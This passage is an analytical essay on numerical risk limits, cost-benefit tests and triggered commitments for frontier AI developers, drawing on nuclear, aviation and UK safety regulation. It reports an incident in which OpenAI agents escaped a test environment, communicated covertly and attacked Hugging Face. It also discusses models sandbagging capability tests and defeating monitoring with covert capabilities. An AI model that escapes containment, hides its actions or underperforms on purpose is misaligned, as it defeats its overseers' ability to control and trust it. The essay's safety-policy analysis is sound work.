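| HSE | Death of any individual, at a "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1 million per year |
| HSE | Accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 per year |

The two figures for radioactive releases look inconsistent, since an early release is one kind of release. The NRC's staff spent years trying to define a "large" release and gave up in 1993, because under any definition the 1 in 1 million goal was far stricter than the commission's health objectives. One of these objectives is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from accidents. The staff later chose the figure for early releases to match that objective. Someone setting a limit for "loss of control" of AI would face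 the same problem, because people have to agree on what counts as loss of control before a number means much.

The units of a limit matter as much as the number. If a fleet of aircraft flies 10 million hours a year, a failure with a probability of 1 in 1 billion per hour will happen about once a century. But that figure is the limit for a single type of failure. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that it comes from a target of one accident per 10 million hours for all systems together, divided among an assumed 100 types of failure. The same fleet could therefore have one such accident a year even if every type of failure met its own limit.

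A limit for AI would need similar arithmetic. If society accepted a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of catastrophe from the whole industry and divided it equally among ten developers, each with eight pathways to catastrophe, the annual limit for one pathway would be 1 in 800,000. A developer that applied the 1 in 10,000 limit to each of its pathways would allow itself 80 times its share of the risk.

#### Why regulators don't rely on the number alone

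The NRC uses its goals to judge whether its regulations are strict enough. It doesn't use them to decide whether a particular plant gets a licence, because it considers the estimates too uncertain. When it compares an estimate with a goal, it uses the mean.

The FAA generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, almost regardless of how unlikely that failure is. It counts several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent.

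Anthropic's argument for a low misalignment rating would probably not pass this test. If its models had strong covert capabilities, they could defeat both the alignment assessment and the monitoring. The FAA would treat that as a single failure, so Anthropic would have to add a safeguard that still worked when the models could hide their actions.

#### Reducing risk below the limit

Under British law, a company still has a duty to reduce risks that fall within the limit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into three regions. It normally rules out an unacceptable risk whatever the benefits, and it usually asks for no further action on a broadly acceptable one. In the region between, a company may go ahead only if it keeps the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means it must add precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate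 to the reduction in risk.

Koessler and colleagues note that critics find this duty vague and think it can discourage innovation. But under it, an AI developer could not stop improving its safeguards just because its risk estimate had fallen slightly below the limit, which is useful when the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Lower limits for larger harms

Many regulators set a lower limit for accidents that could kill more people. They draw a frequency-severity curve, also called an F-N curve, which shows for each number of deaths N how often an accident may kill at least that many. A simple version is

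F(N) = F₀ × (N₀ / N)ᵃ

F₀ is the highest acceptable frequency for an accident that kills N₀ people or more. The exponent a determines how quickly the limit falls as the number of deaths rises. If a is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be one-tenth as frequent. A higher exponent gives extra weight to large accidents. In 1980 an advisory committee to the NRC proposed weighting early deaths with an exponent of 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths in one accident would count as much as about 4,000 deaths in separate accidents.

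HSE provides a starting point of 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 per year. It doesn't specify an exponent in setting this limit, so the one used here is an assumption. With an exponent of 1, the limit for a billion deaths is

(1 / 5,000) × (50 / 1,000,000,000) = 1 in 100 billion per year

Suppose an analyst estimates a 0.1% annual chance that misaligned AI kills a billion people or more. That is 100 million times the limit. Higher exponents make the gap wider:

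| Exponent | Limit for a billion deaths, per year | How far 0.1% exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 billion | 100 million times |
| 1.2 | About 1 in 2.9 trillion | About 2.9 billion times |
| 2 | 1 in 2 quintillion | 2 quadrillion times |

#### Why the extension is contestable

The calculation extends a limit for 50 deaths to a harm 20 million times larger. HSE based the limit on the risk from the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, which Parliament had discussed and ministers had judged just tolerable. HSE warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit even a burst dam or a crush at a stadium.

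Official limits differ even for much smaller harms. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that British regulators treated a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year as unacceptable for transporting dangerous substances. Swiss regulators set that threshold at 1 in 1 billion for tunnels and fixed installations.

HSE also limits each member of the public's risk of death to 1 in 10,000 per year, which allows a much higher chance of catastrophe. If a billion of the world's 8 billion people died, each person would have a one in eight chance of being among them. A 0.1% annual chance of the catastrophe therefore gives each person a 1 in 8,000 annual chance of dying in it. To meet HSE's limit, the developer would need to reduce the chance of the catastrophe by only a fifth, to 0.08% per year, which is 80 million times the limit from the curve.

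The more lenient answer isn't necessarily the better one. HSE points out that a risk can be small for each individual and still be unacceptable for society as a whole, so it has a separate limit for accidents with many deaths. The individual limit is also the same whether the deaths happen separately or all at once, so it doesn't account for what a billion deaths at once would do to the survivors.

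The stricter limit is impractical because nobody can show that the risk from an advanced AI system is below 1 in 100 billion. The chance of a mistake in the argument would be far greater than that. A government that enforced such a limit would in effect ban the technology or invite developers to submit estimates that aren't credible. Still, a 0.1% annual chance of a billion deaths exceeds both limits, so anyone who accepts that estimate and wants to call the risk tolerable needs a different standard.

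### What AI rules and policies require

The main AI rules contain no comparable number. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring a limit. According to the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers that sign it promise to specify criteria for accepting "systemic risks", determine whether each model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to proceed. CSET explains that developers do this by estimating the probability and severity of harm and comparing the results with measurable tiers defined beforehand. Each developer writes its own tiers, which must refer to a model's capabilities and may also include estimates of risk.

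The code is voluntary, and a developer can comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce the rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The law covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. HSE sets a limit of 1 in 5,000 per year for accidents of about that size, but California does not set a maximum frequency. METR (2025) has drafted a sample framework that draws on SB 53 and the European code.

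New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The Act doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

| Rule or policy | What triggers stronger precautions or a decision to stop | Maximum probability of catastrophe |
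|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Criteria that each developer defines, based on capabilities | None set; developers may add one |
| California's SB 53 | Thresholds that each developer publishes | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer's published framework | None |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Capability thresholds | None |

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they would add safeguards. They also found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. These companies still organise their policies around capabilities. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic recommended a standard for models that could significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, make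 novel chemical or biological weapons. A developer of such a model should make "a strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This standard limits added risk, but Anthropic did not specify how large an increase would be significant.

### Limits on risk or on capabilities

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting limits on risk itself. A limit on risk directly addresses the harm society cares about, whereas a capability may turn out to be harmless. It also lets a developer compare different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. And it leaves the choice of safeguards open, so a rule written today would not lock in methods that may soon be outdated.

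Their main objection is that nobody can estimate AI risk reliably. A strict limit also rewards developers for producing low estimates, which the uncertainty makes easy. As one remedy, they suggest having different people estimate each step of a pathway, so that nobody can aim for a particular total. Choosing the limit also requires difficult value judgements, such as how much weight to give future generations. But companies already make those judgements, without stating them, whenever they release a model.

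Capabilities are easier to measure, so Koessler and colleagues recommend a combination. A developer first sets a limit on risk, then works out which capabilities would bring the risk above it, and mainly uses those capabilities to make decisions. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of catastrophe through sabotage. The developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its model will attempt sabotage during the year, and a 10% chance that undetected sabotage would lead to a catastrophe. The highest acceptable chance c that the model escapes detection is given by

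0.01 × c × 0.1 = 0.00001

so c is 1%. A model that evaded realistic monitoring in 5% of tests would be over the threshold, and the developer would have to add safeguards that stopped at least four-fifths of those successes.

The threshold is only as reliable as the other two numbers. If the chance of attempted sabotage were 10% instead of 1%, c would fall to 0.1%. If a developer publishes only the capability threshold, readers cannot see the uncertain risk estimates behind it. Publishing the calculation would let them challenge it.

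A misaligned model might also deliberately underperform on the test and so appear to be below the threshold. Developers therefore need to set these thresholds well below the dangerous level and act once a test is saturated.

Later work has not settled the matter. In established risk management, organisations choose their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established methods and may undermine them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) still lists "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk" as a research priority for biological and chemical misuse. A reliable numerical limit is probably further away for misalignment than for misuse, where analysts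 can at least study past attackers.

Koessler and colleagues think that, until estimates improve, a limit on risk should inform decisions without determining them. A developer that exceeded the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, which could then block the release. The NRC uses its goals in a similar way. Adopting such a limit would be a substantial change for AI companies, because they would have to write down a number.

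### Whether rivals' risks excuse a developer's own

A developer might accept that the total risk from AI is too high and still argue that its own contribution is small. Rivals are building similar systems, so if it stopped, the danger would remain. This is an argument for judging a developer by its marginal risk.

For cyberattacks and other dangers that existed before AI, a limit should cover only the marginal risk, which is the increase AI causes. Koessler and colleagues add that this increase should be measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For misalignment, the only possible baseline is the risk from other AI systems, so each developer's systems count toward every other developer's baseline.

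Suppose ten companies are racing to build superintelligence, and whichever succeeds first will create a 10% chance of human extinction. If one company withdraws, the other nine carry on and the risk stays at 10%, so the marginal risk from that company is about zero. The same is true of each of the ten, although the risk would disappear if they all stopped. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers can include their competitors' expected systems in the baseline for measuring marginal risk, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

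Anthropic partly answers this objection by also assessing absolute risk, which is the risk if the whole industry acted as Anthropic does. In the example, that would be 10%, and no company could excuse its own risk by pointing to the others. But Anthropic has not set a numerical limit for either measure, so it could report both without settling which one it will use to decide whether to continue. The absolute measure is also hypothetical, and the real risk is higher if rivals are more careless than Anthropic.

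The argument from marginal risk is strongest when a company's withdrawal would increase the risk. If the most careful of the ten companies left and a careless one took its place at the front, the risk might rise from 10% to 12%. A company that cares about consequences would then have a reason to stay. But every company has an incentive to think of itself as the careful one, so outsiders would need evidence that its practices are safer and that its presence changes who leads.

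A company can also change what its rivals do. Anthropic acknowledges that it may speed up other developers, who can train their models on its models' outputs, learn from its leaked secrets, and attract investment because it has shown that AI is profitable. Suppose a developer's own models add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction, while its progress raises the risk its rivals pose from 5% to 5.5%. Its marginal risk is then about 0.6 points, and an assessment of only its own models would leave out the 0.5 points that come through its rivals.

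Anthropic does not know whether faster development makes the world safer or more dangerous overall. Faster development would leave less time for safety research and regulation, but it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. The company calls these effects "meaningful caveats" to its low ratings. They could be the largest term in an estimate of marginal risk.

### Whether the benefits outweigh the risk

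People accept many risks because of what they gain. HSE notes that each person in Britain has roughly a 1 in 1 million chance per year of being killed by electricity, but that electricity also saves many more lives through heating, lighting and medical equipment. A developer could make a similar case for AI, which might cure diseases or help prevent other disasters.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It rated the risks as low, and argued that staying among the leading developers allows it to do three kinds of good:

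- Directing AI towards especially useful work. It gives nonprofits discounts of 70% to 75% on some products, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its tools for searching scientific literature in the previous 28 days.
- Making safety practices cheap and practical enough for other companies to adopt and for governments to require.
- Informing the public and policymakers about what AI can do and how dangerous it is.

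Anthropic counted only benefits beyond those the industry would provide anyway, which is the right comparison for marginal risk. But it put no value on the benefits and no number on the risk. With $10 million as the value of preventing a death, the benefits needed to justify a risk of extinction vary enormously with what "low" means:

| If the added chance of extinction is | Expected deaths | Benefits needed |
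|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | $80 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $8 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $800 billion |

Discounts and scientific tools might justify the first risk in the table, but could hardly justify the last. The table covers only extinction and counts only people alive now, so the benefits needed to justify each risk could be higher.

Anthropic's influence on safety could matter far more than its products. If its work lowered the industry's chance of causing extinction from 5% to 4.9%, it would prevent 8 million expected deaths, 100 times the expected deaths in the last row. But if Anthropic also accelerated the industry enough to raise the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the effects would cancel out. The company lists safety methods and policies it has developed and says some are now widely used, but it doesn't estimate how much they have reduced the risk.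 It also can't say whether accelerating the industry raises or lowers the risk. The report's conclusion might be right, but estimates of these two effects would do the most to settle it, and the report has neither.

Other industries have also struggled to measure benefits. Koessler and colleagues describe how shipping regulators used company revenues to estimate how much benefit justifies each expected death. The regulators took the ratio from aviation because of its good data and safety record. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenues may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries. Revenues could also overstate the benefits, since they leave out harm to people who are not customers.

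#### Who gains and who consented

Even if the total benefits exceed the total risk, the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. Anthropic's owners, employees and customers gain most directly from its success. Wider benefits, such as new medicines, could eventually reach nearly everyone, though not equally. A catastrophe could kill people who had never used AI, and extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. A cost-benefit test that only compares totals doesn't account for who benefits and who is at risk.

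The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets a risk limit ten times stricter for members of the public, who bear a risk for the sake of society as a whole, than for workers. It combines cost-benefit reasoning with a principle of equity, under which everyone is entitled to a certain level of protection. Benefits to others do not normally make a risk above the limit acceptable.

Eight billion people cannot each consent to a company's plans, and requiring unanimous consent would block almost any new technology. Governments can decide on their citizens' behalf, as British ministers did for Canvey Island. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set limits on AI risk. Even a regulator would not represent everyone at risk, because a catastrophe could kill people in countries whose governments had no say. In February, Anthropic judged whether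 its own activities passed the test. It wrote that it might have to rely more on its analysis of benefits if the risks rose, and in August it raised its misalignment rating.

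## Choosing precautions and deciding when to revise them

A developer with a risk limit knows when it has to act, but still has to decide how much to spend and on what. Those decisions are hard when the probability estimate may be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A planner whose best guess is a 1% chance of extinction from AI may also have to allow for 0.01% and 10%. Some precautions are worth taking at all three figures, and others only at the higher ones.

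### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans reduced economic activity by about 4% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

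Jones's model has a single risk of extinction, which either happens or doesn't at the end of a set period. Until then, society divides its income between consumption and safety. If it spends y years' worth of GDP on safety in total, the remaining risk is

p × [(1 − f) + f × (1 − k)ʸ]

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| p: risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
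| f: share of the risk that money could remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| k: share of that part which one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Length of the period | 10 years | 5 to 20 years |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

Society should keep spending until another dollar on safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. With the baseline inputs, this means spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 1.58 years' worth in total. The risk falls from 1% to

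1% × [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5¹·⁵⁸] ≈ 0.67%

If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best amount to spend would be 5.9% of GDP. If society also cared about one future generation the size of the present one, it would be 29.5%. Jones ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the table. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third.

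Recommended spending falls to zero when risks are low and when spending is ineffective. With the other inputs at their baseline, Jones finds that society should spend nothing if the risk is 0.1%, and the same must hold at 0.01%. Solving Jones's equation for a risk of 10% gives about 40% of GDP. A planner who thinks the risk could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10% therefore gets answers ranging from zero to about 40% of GDP.

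The model is just as sensitive to how much risk the spending removes, and nobody has measured that. At the baseline values, the first $10 billion of worldwide spending would remove about 0.0035% of the risk. The $10 billion safeguard in the earlier examples removed half the risk, making it more than 10,000 times as effective. Both figures are assumptions. *The Economics of p(doom)* avoids the question by estimating what society would pay to remove the danger completely. It arrives at a figure of at least 10% of consumption every year, even for someone who puts the risk at about 1%, but complete safety isn't available at that price.

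Jones's argument is strong evidence that a 1% risk would justify national-scale spending. It is much less useful for setting a budget, and a planner will usually learn more by judging precautions one at a time.

### Break-even at three probabilities

A break-even calculation avoids having to know how well a precaution works. It gives the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the cost, and people can then ask whether the precaution could plausibly achieve that much:

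smallest worthwhile reduction = cost / harm

If extinction is valued at $550 trillion, as before, a $10 billion precaution must lower its probability by at least 1 in 55,000 to justify its cost. Whether that is a large reduction depends on the initial risk.

| Cost | Smallest worthwhile reduction | Share of a 0.01% risk | Share of a 1% risk | Share of a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 5.5 million | 0.18% | 0.0018% | 0.00018% |
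| $10 billion | 1 in 55,000 | 18% | 0.18% | 0.018% |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 550 | Impossible | 18% | 1.8% |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 55 | Impossible | Impossible | 18% |

A $100 million precaution is worth taking at all three probabilities if it removes about one part in 550 of the risk. Several of the measures that came up in earlier sections probably cost far less than that at any one company:

- planting known failures in the records to find out how many the monitors miss
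- checking test environments for open internet connections before each run
- keeping records long enough to search them again after an incident
- rehearsing a shutdown
- paying outsiders to look for missing pathways

Most of these precautions would be worth taking even if the risk of extinction were zero, because they also protect a company against ordinary accidents, lawsuits and theft.

A $10 billion programme passes at 0.01% only if it removes nearly a fifth of the risk, which is possible but would need to be justified. Measures that cost trillions, such as a long worldwide halt, pass only at the higher risk estimates. Valuing each life at $10 million lowers every threshold in the table by a factor of about 145, so the $1 trillion measure would pass at 0.01% if it removed an eighth of the risk.

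The table refers to the risk from the whole industry, so a company responsible for a tenth of that risk must remove ten times as large a share of its own to achieve the same reduction. The calculation also leaves out any risk that a precaution creates elsewhere, which must be subtracted from the benefit before the comparison is made.

### Choosing steps that someone can undo

When an estimate may be badly wrong, a reversible step is worth more than an irreversible one. A developer that gives a model to a hundred customers can add more later or withdraw the model. But if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can keep a copy permanently. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if the harm would be irreversible.

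The principle has limits, because a series of reversible steps can add up to an irreversible one. This can happen if each release leads more hospitals and governments to rely on a model until nobody is willing to switch it off. Holding back can also do irreversible harm, since patients may die waiting for a medicine that AI could have helped to discover sooner.

### Layering safeguards

Suppose a developer has three safeguards, and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

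0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the three safeguards always fail together, the second and third add nothing, and 10% of dangerous actions get through. Most real systems fall somewhere between this and full independence, and even a small shared weakness can remove most of the benefit. Suppose that in 2% of cases one cause defeats all three safeguards at once, and that the rest of their failures are independent. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, but about 2.05% of dangerous actions get past all three, 20 times as many as if all failures were independent.

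Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower this only to about 2.00%. Adding one that also misses 10% but does not share the weakness would lower it to about 0.2%. A developer should therefore focus on finding what could defeat several safeguards together, and on adding a safeguard that would still work in that case.

One lesson OpenAI drew from the break-in at Hugging Face is that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of each other. Its technical report on the incident describes agents that were supposed to be isolated in a test environment. In May they began to communicate through Artifactory, a shared system for storing software packages, and in July they used a previously unknown flaw in the same system to get out. OpenAI had also switched off certain safeguards during the tests so that the results would reflect what the models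 could do, although it found that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

### Paying for information before an irreversible choice

Information is worth paying for if it could change a decision. Suppose a developer is about to take an irreversible step that would bring society $100 billion of benefits. There is a 1% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw. If it does, the step carries a 2% chance of a $550 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $11 trillion. Going ahead without further tests has an expected value of

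$100 billion − 0.01 × $11,000 billion = −$10 billion

so the developer should not go ahead. A perfect test would allow it to proceed in the 99% of cases where there is no flaw, for an expected gain of $99 billion. Real tests are worse. If a test catches 80% of flawed models and raises a false alarm for 10% of sound ones, a developer that proceeds only after a clean result can expect to gain

0.99 × 0.9 × $100 billion − 0.01 × 0.2 × $10,900 billion ≈ $67 billion

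The developer should be willing to pay up to $67 billion for this test, or to wait for it if waiting costs less than that. The test is worth nothing in two situations. If the benefits of the step were $10 trillion, the developer would do better to proceed even after an alarm, so the test could not affect the decision. And if flawed models can recognise the test and always pass it, a clean result doesn't change the estimated risk, and the developer should still refuse to go ahead. More research is a poor precaution when nobody can say which result would change the decision.

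### Commitments that evidence triggers

A developer can also decide in advance how it will respond to new evidence, for the same reason it should set a risk limit early. The plan has to specify what evidence triggers it, who must act, what they must do, and by when.

| Part | Vague version | Specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model shows concerning behaviour | A model communicates or acts across the boundary of its test environment, or monitors miss more than 2 of 20 planted failures |
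| Owner | Senior leadership | The head of security, who has no part in product launches |
| Deadline | Promptly | Within 24 hours |
| Action | Consider further safeguards | Suspend all runs with the same kind of access until an outside evaluator confirms the repair |

The vague version doesn't oblige anyone to decide whether a behaviour is "concerning", and a single meeting is enough to "consider" safeguards. The events at OpenAI suggest the harm that can follow. The journalists Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that an internal team saw an agent using the agents' message board in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and later that month around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The specific trigger in the table would have stopped the tests in May. Such a trigger is easy to write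 with hindsight, which is a reason to define triggers broadly, by boundaries that no model should cross, rather than by listing particular tricks.

A precise trigger still fails if the developer can rewrite it. Suppose the monitors miss a third planted failure a week before a launch. Someone argues, perhaps sincerely, that one of the three was unrealistic and should not count. The score becomes 2 misses out of 19, and the launch goes ahead. Having an outside body keep the original wording and approve any change would at least make this harder to do quietly.

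annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule with this kind of protection. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model in training. Under the rule, a developer could not use a new checkpoint for anything except safety testing until a fixed number of days after giving an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. The hash makes it impossible to swap in another version or to change the starting date. There is an exception for emergencies, but it covers only one named checkpoint and one specific incident, and a public body has to confirm it afterwards.

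The rule's weak point is the condition for covering a family of models. One of the family's checkpoints must be "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait, and the developer makes the first judgement. A developer in a hurry would have a strong incentive to judge its new model only slightly better. The proposal includes a penalty for misjudging this but doesn't specify its size.

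Statements by company leaders often leave out even more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that AI can be built safely and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." Stopping is the action, and Amodei is the obvious owner because he is Anthropic's chief executive, but he doesn't give a trigger, meaning an observation that would change his mind.

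### Delay as a precaution

In the same essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

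The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated how long such measures would delay the capabilities that people worry about. Eli Lifland (2026) reports the results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
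|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

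A six-week pause in pretraining causes a delay of only a few days because Anthropic's research continues during the pause. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new AI model, but researchers can meanwhile keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

#### The case for the postponement

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic really gave up that much of its position, the sacrifice is evidence that it takes the risk seriously, and competitors may find it easier to do the same. The purpose of the pause also matters, because stolen weights can't be recovered and it makes sense to have security in place before training the model. A forecast of when dangerous capabilities will arrive doesn't measure that benefit.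 One commenter on the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

#### The case against

Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which no American company could manage without an agreement with China. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei hoped in September for "an extra year or two", and find that the current proposals would not provide it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers even the best practice Anthropic is trying to spread "woefully inadequate". Another commenter on the forum asked how anyone could tell a real pause from a natural gap between training runs, when the company was just using its computers for something else.

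Delay also does harm if AI is as useful as its developers hope. In his slides, Jones (2025) calculates that a fairly cautious society would accept no more than about a 2% risk of extinction in exchange for faster growth, but around 25% if AI also halved death rates. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number, delaying it by two and a half days would lead to about 200,000 more deaths. Counting only people alive now, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 40,000. To do so, it would have to remove about a quarter of a 0.01% risk, but less than 0.3% of a 1% risk. Unlike the cheap measures above, delay for its own sake is therefore not clearly worthwhile at all three probabilities.

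The strongest reason for this postponement is therefore the work Anthropic does during it. The announcement gives a minimum length and a purpose, but not the measurements that would show Anthropic had met the higher standard. Tying the end of the postponement to a test result, such as an outside team failing to steal the weights, would be more useful than tying it to a date in January.

### Updating after a near miss

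People tend to see a near miss either as proof of danger or as proof that the safeguards work. Bayes' rule gives the weight each view deserves.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that its safeguards are strong, in which case the risk of catastrophe over the next six months is 0.01%, and a 10% chance that they are weak, in which case it is 1%. The overall risk is

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% ≈ 0.11%

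The developer expects a near miss in any six months with a probability of 5% if the safeguards are strong and 50% if they are weak. Then one happens. The probability that the safeguards are weak becomes

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53%

and the risk of catastrophe rises to about 0.53%, almost five times the earlier figure.

The developer can learn more from the near miss by checking whether the safeguards worked as designed or luck prevented the harm. Suppose strong safeguards would stop 9 in 10 near misses and weak ones only 1 in 5, with luck preventing harm in the rest.

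| Evidence from six months | Chance that safeguards are weak | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 0.11% |
| No near miss | 5.5% | 0.065% |
| A near miss that safeguards stopped as designed | 20% | 0.21% |
| A near miss that ended well by luck | 90% | 0.90% |

In this example, even a near miss that the safeguards handled perfectly doubles the estimate, because strong safeguards would probably have prevented the situation. Writing down the likelihoods before an incident matters more than the invented numbers used here, because a developer that chooses its likelihoods afterward can justify almost any conclusion.

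The Hugging Face incident was a near miss in this sense. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the immediate consequences were limited but could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid. Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models had attacked it. This and the warnings that OpenAI missed put the incident much closer to the last row of the table than to the one above it.

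The developer also has to decide which estimate an incident affects. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first understood the event mainly as a security issue and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A company that stopped at the first explanation would have repaired the software and left its estimate of misalignment risk unchanged, even though the evidence about the models' behaviour would still apply beyond the flaw it had fixed.

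### Giving each estimate an expiry date

An estimate can become wrong as models improve, even without an incident. If the risk doubles every four months, a six-month-old estimate is too low by a factor of about 2.8. Every published estimate should therefore have an expiry date, and should expire earlier if there is a serious incident, a clear jump in capability or a change in the safeguards.

The review date should depend on the speed of AI progress. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, an estimate meant to last six months is out of date after three. Forecasters sometimes have to revise even sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts within days of METR's estimate. Previously, the forecaster in the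 group who expected the fastest progress had given a 50% chance that AI would match the best human AI researchers before 2029. After the update, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

An expiry date needs a consequence, or the old estimate will stay in use while everyone waits for the new one. One option is to allow the developer to keep running its existing models after an estimate lapses, but not to give a more capable model wider access. A late report would then restrict the company that is supposed to write it.

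### Access for outside evaluators

The people who decide whether a trigger has been met or an estimate has expired should not all work for the developer. Outsiders also need to see more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might cause the most harm inside the company, months before release, and the outcome may depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model.

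Both companies have begun to allow this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and access to internal tools. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they will examine evidence that the company withholds from the public and report their conclusions. In November, OpenAI announced similar work with METR and three other organisations. One of them will send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

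Outside evaluators still face limits on what they can see and share. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions, but warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

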